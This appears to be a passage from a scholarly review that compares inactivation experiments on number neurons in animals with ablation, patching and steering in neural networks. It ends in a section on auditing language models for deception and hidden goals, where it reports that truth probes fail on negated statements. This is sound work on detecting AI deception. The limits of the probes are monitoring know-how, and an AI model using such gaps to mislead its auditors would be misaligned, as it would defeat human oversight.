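Silencing VIP slowed responses by similar amounts in the two tasks but did not change accuracy in either. The slowing was not quite significant in the late trials alone (p = 0.08), but a model of all 65,000 trials gave very strong evidence that the drug affected response times, mainly for dots on the affected side.

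Silencing LIP reduced accuracy and slowed responses in both tasks. Going by the last row of the table, colour accuracy fell by about seven percentage points and number accuracy by about three, whereas silencing a specialised number area would reduce number accuracy more. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and did not appear in the model of all trials. That model gave weak evidence that number responses slowed slightly more than colour responses, but the late trials did not confirm this. DeWind and colleagues concluded that neither area has a special role in comparing numbers beyond its role in comparing colours.

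The slowed responses are hard to interpret because the drug may have delayed the eye movement rather than the comparison. The dots appeared at least 470 milliseconds before the signal to move. A response 60 milliseconds after that signal is faster than a monkey can normally react, so the monkeys had probably already decided and were anticipating the signal.

### How much the null result excludes

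Silencing VIP caused no detectable selective loss, but it may still have lowered number accuracy by up to about four points more than colour accuracy, based on a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and their spread. For LIP, the interval runs from almost no difference to an extra loss of about eight points for colour, so a substantial selective loss for number is unlikely.

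Whether four points is a lot depends on what the uninjected side of the brain can do. Suppose each side estimates number with independent errors, and the brain averages the two estimates. Losing one side would increase the noise by a factor of √2. A monkey that was right 82% of the time, the average for the number task, would drop to about 74%. The experiment would probably have detected a selective loss of that size. But if most of the error arises earlier in vision, both sides share it, and losing one side would reduce accuracy much less. The intact side could plausibly help, since Viswanathan and Nieder found number-selective VIP cells whose receptive fields did not restrict them to one part of the screen.

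The displays also confounded number with proportion, because the group with more red dots always had the higher proportion of red. If the correct group had 11 red dots and 5 blue ones, the other had 5 red and 11 blue. A monkey could have picked the redder group in both tasks. If it did, similar losses in the two tasks would be unsurprising, whatever VIP and LIP contribute to processing number.

DeWind and colleagues included a partial safeguard. In half of the trials, the red dots in each group covered the same total area as the other dots, so neither group had more red on the screen. The monkeys were still right on 78% to 79% of these trials, well above chance, compared with 87% to 88% when dot size varied at random. Overall redness cannot explain all their choices, but the proportion of dots that were red still could. So could the size of the red dots, which were smaller than the others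 in the correct group on the equal-area trials. Since the total was the same in both groups, a monkey could also choose without comparing them, by looking at one and judging whether most of its dots were red.

The experiment also lacked a third task that the drug should not affect. When performance drops on both tasks, the cause could be a problem with vision, attention, decisions or eye movements. DeWind and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a task in which the monkeys look towards a remembered location without comparing anything. They argue against a severe problem with vision or movement, because the monkeys remained well above chance and failed to look at either group on only about 5% of trials with or without the drug, but subtler problems remain possible.

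Colour may also have been too similar to number to serve as a control. In both tasks the monkeys compared amounts, either the number of red dots or the degree of redness. If the intraparietal sulcus compares magnitudes of every kind, silencing it should impair performance on both. DeWind and colleagues suggest adding a task with clear categories, such as telling one shape from another, to test this.

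### Experiments that found a number deficit

Other experiments have found the selective loss that DeWind and colleagues did not find. They describe one in which Sawamura, Shima and Tanji (2010) trained monkeys to make a set number of movements, then silenced parietal area 5 with muscimol. The monkeys became worse at producing the correct number but not at a control task that used the same movements. Using the same movements in both tasks strengthens the experiment, because weakness or clumsiness would have affected both.

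DeWind and colleagues call it the strongest evidence for specialised number processing in the monkey parietal cortex, but question whether monkeys use the same process to produce a number of movements and to judge a number of dots. Making five movements requires a monkey to keep track of how many it has already made, which looking at five dots does not require. The VIP recordings by Seidler and colleagues described earlier suggest some overlap, because cells there responded to number in a task that also required monkeys to produce it.

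Muscimol has also affected performance on number tasks when injected outside the parietal cortex. Sun, Li and Ma (2022), in *Muscimol-induced inactivation of the ventral prefrontal cortex impairs counting performance*, found that silencing this frontal area made monkeys count less well. The prefrontal cortex also supports memory and attention, so the result is informative about number only to the extent that the monkeys could still do matched tasks that didn't involve number.

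Tuo Liang and colleagues reported a dissociation between number and magnitude in rats in *Disparate processing of numerosity and associated continuous magnitudes in rats* (*Science Advances*, 2024). According to CUHK in Touch's *Can rats become mathematicians* (2024), the rats heard 2, 6 or 10 pulses of sound and pressed the matching button for food. The researchers used an algorithm to vary the length of each pulse, the total sound time and the length of the whole sequence, so they could separate the influence of each from that of number. When the researchers blocked the posterior parietal cortex, the rats reportedly became worse at using number, but their sense of magnitude was unaffected, as Gibb also describes in *Can animals count?* (2024).

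Comparing number with duration would be a better test than comparing number with colour, because duration could explain an apparent response to number. The strength of the comparison depends on how the researchers measured magnitude. If the rats performed normally on a separate duration task of equal difficulty, that would be good evidence that they could still judge duration. If "sense of magnitude" means only the small influence of duration on the rats' choices about number, that influence might show no change simply because it was already weak and hard to measure. Yung Wing-ho, one of the study's leaders, concludes that the brain has a specific area for numbers. A single dissociation cannot establish that, because the area could also be needed for abilities that nobody tested.

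An earlier experiment found that rats could do a related task without the same region. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich and colleagues played clicks from speakers on the left and right, and rats had to choose the side with more. When muscimol silenced the posterior parietal cortex, the rats still used all the clicks they heard, over periods of up to a second. Silencing an area in the prefrontal cortex did change how they used the clicks. The two experiments' findings are compatible if the parietal cortex helps a rat match a total to a learned number but not compare two running totals, or if rats choose a side by comparing click rates, which does not require a total.

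*Population coding of quantity discrimination in mouse posterior parietal cortex* reports that inhibiting the posterior parietal cortex of mice abolished their preference for the larger of two amounts of food, while inhibiting other parts of the cortex did not. The effect therefore depends on where the intervention takes place. The experiment does not show which ability the mice lost, because a larger amount of food also takes up more space and probably smells stronger. Separating the effects of amount, space and smell would require a second task.

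### Recovery while the area is still silent

An animal can also perform normally because other brain areas have taken over. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen quickly in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, using muscimol in three and a genetically engineered receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on one side.

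At first, the monkeys avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced area. When that target was correct, they chose it only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% to 100% for the target on the other side. This bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, later sessions also began with a weaker bias. Recordings confirmed that the cells stayed silent throughout, so the recovery must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the other side of the brain, the frontal cortex or a part of LIP the drug had missed.

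The recovery was specific to the trained task. At the end of a session, two of the monkeys still ignored a treat on the affected side when offered one on each side. If Jeurissen and colleagues had averaged over a long session, they might have concluded that LIP contributed little to these decisions. Two earlier studies had found a tiny bias or no effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that those studies silenced too little of LIP, since their own injections covered about 1.5 times as much tissue.

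Rapid recovery only partly fits the results of DeWind and colleagues. Their effects were strongest late in a session, after more than 1,000 trials, when Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys would already have recovered. Slow spread of the drug may explain the delay. Recovery from one session to the next could still have weakened the average effect, and comparing each monkey's first muscimol session with its later ones would help to test this. A simpler possibility is that the effect of silencing LIP looked small in their study because both groups of dots were on the same side of the screen, one above the other, so a bias against that side would not favour either answer.

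If two brain areas can do the same job, one can compensate for the loss of the other. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion research, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both send signals directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. An animal that permanently loses one has trouble moving its eyes only briefly, but the trouble persists if it loses both. Testing each area alone would suggest, wrongly, that neither matters. Number neurons occur in both the parietal and the prefrontal cortex, so silencing either area alone could give the same misleading result. Language models can also compensate for a removed part.

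### Damage to areas that were never silenced

An impairment can mislead too, because silencing one area changes the input to others. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues studied precise movements learned by rats and courtship songs learned by songbirds. Temporarily silencing the rats' motor cortex, or a region called Nif in the birds, severely disrupted these skills. But after permanent lesions of the same areas, the skills came back without retraining.

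Silencing Nif disrupted the birds' song by causing abnormal activity in HVC, an area that controls song and receives signals from Nif. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC adjusted to the missing input within days, and the song recovered at the same time. The birds could therefore sing a learned song without Nif, but only when HVC worked normally, which a sudden loss of input from Nif prevented.

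*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* calls an area's role instructive if its activity contains the information that guides behaviour, and permissive if the area only keeps other areas able to work. A calculator's power cable has a permissive role, since cutting it stops every calculation even though the cable does none of the arithmetic.

An animal can recover from a lesion because the lost area had only a permissive role or because another area learned to replace it. The songbird result is convincing because the researchers measured HVC directly and found that its recovery matched the bird's. Without such measurements, a deficit that appears during silencing and disappears after a lesion fits either explanation.

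A control task can help rule out a general disruption. If silencing the parietal cortex disrupted the whole prefrontal cortex, colour judgements should suffer along with number. But if VIP supplies most of the input to the prefrontal number cells and little to the colour cells, silencing VIP could impair number alone, even if the prefrontal cells made the decision. The rat study has the same weakness, since the parietal cortex might support a number circuit elsewhere.

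The drug can also spread beyond its target. A larger injection is more likely to silence the whole target, but also more likely to reach neighbouring areas. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on hearing, notes that tissue the drug misses in the target can hide a deficit, while silenced tissue next to the target can exaggerate one. VIP and LIP lie side by side in the same groove, so it is difficult to silence all of one without affecting the other.

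### Goffart's case against parietal number neurons

Laurent Goffart, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University, used the inactivation results in a broader criticism of number neurons, *Epistemological evaluation of evidence for ‘number’ neurons in the parietal cortex* (2026). His two main arguments concern whether other neurons could use the signal and whether monkeys need it.

The first concerns how small the signal is. In two example VIP cells, the difference between the preferred number and its neighbours was only three to six spikes over about 600 milliseconds. A cell that receives these spikes also receives hundreds or thousands of others. Goffart asks how the receiving cell could pick out so few, and argues that combining the activity of many number neurons does not solve the problem.

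Combining them does help, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose each number cell produces an average of nine spikes for its preferred number and six for a neighbouring one, with a standard deviation of 2.7 from trial to trial. If a receiving cell averages the spikes of N such cells, the standard deviation of the average is:

2.7 × √( (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N )

Here ρ is the correlation between the random fluctuations of any two cells. If the fluctuations are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 cells reduces the noise to a tenth while leaving the difference of three spikes unchanged. Correlated fluctuations do not average out completely, so adding cells helps less. The table gives the share of trials on which the receiving cell's total input would fall on the correct side of a threshold halfway between the two numbers.

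| Input to the receiving cell | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 number cell | 71% |
| 100 number cells, independent | over 99.9% |
| 100 number cells, ρ = 0.1 | 95% |
| The same, plus 1,000 unrelated cells with ρ = 0.1 among themselves | 57% |
| The same, with connections from the unrelated cells a tenth as strong | 89% |

The last two rows show that Goffart has identified a real requirement. If a cell weighted all its inputs equally, unrelated activity could hide the number signal. But connections between neurons differ in strength and change with learning, and a cell that responds more strongly to number neurons can recover most of the information. This calculation does not prove that VIP's targets have such connections, but it shows that a difference of a few spikes per cell is no reason to think they couldn't. If it were, the same objection would apply to much of the cortex, where individual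 cells often signal colours, faces or directions with similarly small changes in firing.

Goffart also points out that the average responses of LIP cells to different numbers take about 400 milliseconds to separate fully. Monkeys had more time than that in the number tasks described here. In the matching task, for example, they had 1.8 seconds before the second set appeared.

The second argument is that if neurons in VIP and LIP were involved in judging number, silencing them should impair number judgements. Goffart writes that silencing VIP did not alter the monkeys' performance and that silencing LIP caused only marginal impairments, then concludes that researchers should question or reject a role for either area. The argument is logically valid, but its first premise is doubtful because an area can contribute to a task without being necessary for it. Jeurissen and colleagues found that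 silencing LIP affected decisions at first but could leave them almost normal within 500 trials.

Goffart summarises the accuracy results correctly but leaves out response times. DeWind and colleagues found that responses clearly slowed after VIP injections, and that in late trials after LIP injections the average response time rose from 52 to 80 milliseconds. These results do not support a special role for number, since colour responses slowed by about as much. But the slowing after VIP injections suggests that they affected relevant tissue, which helps Goffart's case by making the unchanged accuracy harder to dismiss as the result of a failed injection.

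Goffart suggests that blurred or double vision could explain the LIP result, because many LIP cells respond to how far away a target is. DeWind and colleagues cannot exclude this without a third task. But Goffart does not discuss Sawamura and colleagues' positive result, which blurred vision would not easily explain if the control task required the same movements and similar visual cues. Goffart also sets frontal areas aside, citing a lack of inactivation studies, although Sun and colleagues had published one in 2022. Goffart's complaint that researchers do not document how long monkeys trained is too broad, since Viswanathan and Nieder reported how many sessions their two animals needed.

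Goffart is right that silencing is a blunt test and proposes a better one, which nobody had yet carried out. Researchers could stimulate the LIP cells whose firing rises with number and see whether monkeys then overestimate how many dots they see. Blurred vision or distraction should cause errors in both directions, whereas a stronger number signal should raise the monkeys' estimates. Jeurissen and colleagues recount that electrical stimulation of LIP has already shifted monkeys' choices about motion in the expected direction. The number experiment would also need trials in which the monkeys judged total area, because stimulating cells that respond to area could produce the same overestimates.

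## Ablation, patching and steering in artificial networks

Goffart's proposed experiment, strengthening a number signal to see whether a monkey reports more dots, would take only a few lines of code in an artificial network. Researchers can change a single unit exactly, without a drug spreading to its neighbours, and undo the change immediately. They can test as many inputs as they like and compare the altered network with an identical copy. But as in a brain, other parts of the network can make up for a missing one. An intervention can also cause a deficit by putting later layers into an abnormal state, and silencing Nif in songbirds had a similar effect.

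### What each intervention changes

The common interventions all test whether a network uses some activity, but they differ in what they show about it. In the table, h is a layer's activation, v is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of a push along v.

| Intervention | New activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the output depend on this activity being present? |
| Mean ablation | its average over many inputs | Does the output depend on how the activity varies between inputs? |
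| Removing a direction | h − (h·v)v | Does the output depend on activity along v? |
| Activation patching | its value for another input | Can this activity carry the difference between the two inputs? |
| Steering | h + αv | Can extra activity along v change the output? |

The difference between zero and mean ablation matters when a unit is always active. If its activation stays between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value they have never received, while setting it to 10 removes only the variation. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that mean ablation did more damage in its image networks. This is probably because many units in such networks output zero for most inputs, so zero is a more typical value than the mean.

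Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate patching with a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved its activity. They then ran it on a recording of rain, replacing the output of one early module with the saved activity. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching either of the next two modules of the same kind also changed the answer.

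These modules can therefore carry the difference between the two recordings, but the recordings probably differed in loudness and pitch as well as in source. The choice of inputs limits which properties patching can separate, just as the choice of dot displays does in studies of number.

Patching and ablating the same unit can also give conflicting results. Suppose two units both store the number of dots, and the network's answer is the larger of the two values. For an image of three dots, both units are at 3. Patching one of them from an image of five dots changes the answer to 5, but setting that unit to zero leaves the answer at 3, because the other unit is still at 3. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related kind of ablation, which changes a network's weights instead of its activity. When a network stores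 information redundantly, a part can matter even if ablating it doesn't change the answer, and a successful patch does not show that the part is necessary.

### Removing a direction and choosing a fair control

Networks often spread a property over many units, so researchers remove a direction instead of a single unit. The product h·v measures how much of the activation lies along v. Take a layer of four units:

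h = (4, 2, 1, 2) and v = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)

h·v = 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4

h − 4.4v = (0.48, −0.64, 1, 2)

The new activation has no component along v, and its components perpendicular to v are unchanged. If the network's performance drops, v may carry information the network relies on, or any change of that size may hurt performance. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers also remove random directions.

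Suppose the random direction is u = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Then h·u = 2.2, and removing u leaves (4, 2, −0.32, 0.24). Both directions have length 1, but removing v moved the activation by 4.4 and removing u moved it by only 2.2. The mismatch is usually worse in a large network. With 4,096 units, the activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, while its component along a direction chosen for its strong signal might be a quarter. Removing the chosen direction would then change the activation 16 times as much, which could do more damage whatever the direction represents.

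A fairer control matches the size of the change. Subtracting 4.4u gives (4, 2, −1.64, −1.52), which moves the activation as far as removing v does, but reverses the activity along u instead of removing it. Another option is to remove a direction that carries as much activity as v but represents something else, such as colour. Steering makes matching easier, because adding αv moves the activation as far as adding αu. In either case, one control direction is too few, since it might matter to the network by chance.

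*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) shows why it matters whether researchers ablate a unit or a direction. One unit in a language model distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction "of equal norm", or length. If the phrase refers to the directions and not to the changes caused by removing them, the ratio is weaker evidence of a specific role than it seems. Damage from small changes often grows with the square of their size, so a direction that carried 12 times as much activity as a random one could produce about the same ratio by itself. The damage was also 1.6 times as large at function words, which is a modest difference but better evidence of a specific role.

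### Selective units are not always important units

Neuroscientists usually find number neurons by their selectivity, and many researchers have looked for important units in networks the same way. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more. They measured each unit's selectivity for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class, and μ_other is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then ablated the units one at a time and measured how much the network's errors increased.

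In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the selectivity of units had almost no correlation with their importance (0.095). In one that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. A unit that responds to half of the classes has low selectivity but can still be informative. But Morcos and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured information instead of selectivity.

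*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single units is a weak test in a redundant network. Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed selective units to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that avoided both problems by discouraging selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. But the result may not extend to every kind of selectivity. In a 2018 study by Ukita, removing units that responded strongly to lines of a particular orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

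More recent work suggests that the importance of a single unit may be hard to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of neurons on two separate halves of the same data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. The effect of removing a group was typically about a tenth the size of its members' summed individual effects, and usually had the opposite sign. Where scores are this unreliable, selectivity could not correlate strongly with them even if it indicated importance. That could explain a correlation near zero, but not the clearly negative one in the photograph network.

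*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the most active features in the later layers of a vision network were not the ones that drove its classification, and that some of these highly active features worked against it.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained image networks, then used the networks' activity to predict responses in human brain areas with the same preferences. Removing the selective units had little effect on the predictions, and using only those units made the predictions substantially worse. Dipani and Ratan Murty concluded that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting brain responses. The experiment did not test whether the networks needed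 the units to recognise faces. The groups of selective units were also small, which could explain part of the result, as it could in the ablation of spontaneous number units.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also found that two standard sets of test images identified very different units in the same network. A unit's label can therefore depend on the images used to find it.

### Compensation within a single pass

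Monkeys took a few hundred trials to recover from losing LIP on one side, whereas a language model can compensate while processing a single word, without learning anything. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by ablating attention heads one at a time. Each head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which the model converts into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

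A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct token. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output for unrelated text and repeated this over a million tokens. In several families of models, many heads showed this self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model predicted a token better without the head.

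Rescaling explains part of self-repair. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the scores grow. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the smaller divisor enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

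Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier layers have written. When a head's output is removed, these neurons have less to cancel. So not all self-repair comes from a backup that does the head's job, in the way the intact side of a monkey's brain might do the other side's job.

Researchers can measure how much the later parts of a network compensate for an ablated head by freezing everything after it, which nobody can do in a brain. With the later parts frozen, the score falls by the head's full direct effect. The difference between this drop and the drop in an ordinary ablation is the compensation, or self-repair. Without this comparison, a small drop could mean either that the head does little or that later parts compensate well.

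### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole layer copies activity that the network produced for another input, whereas patching one direction combines part of that activity with the rest of the original, which may create a state that never occurs normally. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For an input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃, because h₂ is always 0 and the output doesn't depend on h₁.

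To patch from input A into input B along a direction v, researchers measure each input's activity along v and add the difference:

patched activation = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

The table shows the results of patching from input 5 into input 1, first along h₃ and then along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
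| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce the right output, but the second does so through h₂, a unit that is normally inactive. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and transfers it to h₂, which does. In ordinary processing, neither unit contributes to the answer.

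Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct answer is "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They looked for a direction that carried the order of the two names in one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, and for another in the residual stream. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% removes the preference and more than 100% reverses it.

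| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All of its activity | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of the direction that later weights can read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% | 14% |

Patching along the learned direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer did not shift the output as intended. Most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that later weights ignore. In the same test, the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Patching along a direction can therefore work as intended, but a successful patch alone does not show whether the effect depends on a part that later weights ignore.

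Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and see it as a fact about distributed representations. They argue that the test of discarding the ignored part would reject even h₃ in the small network, because they calculate that patching along the remaining part of h₃ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 by leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network with only one output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the example doesn't support the test, but the reason is different from the one they give. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

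Wu and colleagues also note that patching along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in preference more informative, because three components with shifts of that size could together change the answer. The −8% for the whole layer is less open to dispute, and suggests that the layer does not normally pass on the order of the names, unless it contains two real signals that cancel, which Makelov and colleagues think unlikely.

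Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this comparison into a general check by proving that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything. In the three-unit network, patching h₃ changes the output by 4, patching along h₁ plus h₂ also changes it by 4, and patching along the remaining direction, h₁ minus h₂, changes it by −4. These add up to 4, the effect of patching all three units. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

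Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect. One direction learned from film reviews moved a model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the excess in the final state mostly disappeared across fourteen models, so it came largely from the training goal rather than the model. Comparing a learned direction with the whole layer is therefore a useful check, but it is incomplete because the misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole layer and would pass.

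### Editing a fact in the wrong place

If an intervention can change a network's behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use, its success is poor evidence of where the network stores information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

Researchers used causal tracing to locate facts in a language model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model predicted "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. They edited facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

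Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where restoring activity has the largest effect. But at layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between that effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

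Edits succeeded almost completely at nearly every layer tested, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. This weakens the evidence against tracing but strengthens the broader point, because an edit that works almost anywhere cannot show where the fact was. Makelov and colleagues suggest that these edits, like some patches, may work by creating a route through a normally dormant direction. Similarly, if steering a model along a "truth" direction makes its answers more truthful, the direction can influence truthfulness, but the model may not use it when it isn't being steered.

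### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction uses patching to test whether a network carries out the steps of a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm compares two groups of dots by counting the left group, counting the right group and choosing the larger. For an image with three dots on the left and five on the right, it answers "right". If the left count is replaced with 6 from another image, it answers "left". Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network's activations and check whether the network also answers "left". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

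To make the swap, researchers need an alignment map, a function that identifies the part of the network's activity corresponding to "left count". DAS usually uses a rotation, which can find a direction but cannot do much calculation of its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, essentially any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output.

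The reason is similar to the problem with powerful decoders. If a layer preserves the whole input, a flexible map can compute the left count itself, even if the network never does, and then produce whatever activity makes the later layers output the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first identifies the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A rotation came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. In a simpler task, however, even the flexible maps reached only about a 50% match with an algorithm that first copied one of the inputs, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough.

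Restricting the map helps but does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that maps combining a rotation with a further linear step could link causally unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. Fitting the same map to an untrained network provides a baseline, as fitting a probe to one does.

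### Designing a more convincing intervention

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs, then predict where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. For number, the prediction can be quantitative. Suppose a network with a Weber fraction of 0.20 compares 10 dots with 12. If a direction carries the number that the network uses, steering the signal for the 10 dots upwards along that direction should change the network's choices by the amount that follows from the linear formula given earlier.

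| Added to the signal for 10 dots | Predicted choices of the 12-dot set |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
| 1 dot | 62% |
| 2 dots | 50% |
| 4 dots | 29% |

A general disturbance could reduce accuracy to 50%, but it would not make the network consistently choose the smaller set. Steering at a series of increasing strengths therefore provides much better evidence than a single large intervention. The same steering should not affect performance on a matched task, such as comparing average dot size, and steering equally strongly along control directions should have little effect on number judgments.

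The activity should also stay within its normal range. In the three-unit network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal and h₂ is always 0, so the state (3, 2, 1) would look abnormal. In a large network, researchers can check whether the altered activity resembles activity from real inputs, or change it only from one naturally occurring pattern to another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. This does not guarantee that the later layers behave normally, but it makes the intervention less likely to activate a dormant pathway.

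Some recent studies meet several of these requirements. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated features in GPT-2 that responded to particular names. Ablating a feature reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by an average of 0.67 logits and had almost no effect on other names. Removing the top five features together lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%. The features therefore had name-specific effects on the model's answers, but the model did not depend on them.

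*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applied a graded series of ablations to Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in cells. The researchers ranked its 324 attention heads by how well they reflected known links between genes, and compared the top-ranked heads with matched random ones. Removing the top-ranked heads did not make the network worse at predicting the effects of altering a gene. Scrambling the heads' attention patterns and silencing MLP layers gave the same result, which rules out a fault peculiar to one method. A null result also needs evidence that some other ablation does lower the score, since otherwise the measure might be insensitive.

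*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports experiments on face-selective units in *Topo-Omni*, a model that arranges its units on a sheet somewhat like the brain's cortex. Activating these units biased the model's responses towards faces whatever the image showed, and the researchers varied how much of the region they activated. Suppressing the top 10% of the units impaired face recognition, with three other categories as control tasks. The activation experiment is evidence that the units are sufficient to produce a face response, and the suppression experiment is evidence that normal face recognition depends on them. The results support each other because a dormant pathway could explain only the activation result, and general damage only the suppression result.

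Showing that a part is unnecessary is harder, because another part may compensate for its loss and hide its role until researchers remove both. The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that, in the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Geneformer's 324 heads alone can form about 3 × 10⁹⁷ groups, so researchers cannot test every combination, even in a network they can control perfectly and rerun at will.

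## Applying these tests when auditing AI systems

Auditors want to know whether a language model believes what it tells users, whether it is trying to mislead them, and whether it has hidden goals. These properties are harder to define than the number of dots on a screen, and much harder to vary. Researchers still usually look for them with a familiar method, training a probe on the model's activity and checking whether it can predict the property.

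### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The statements covered six subjects, such as animals and inventions, and they tested each probe on a subject absent from its training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b and then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

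| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

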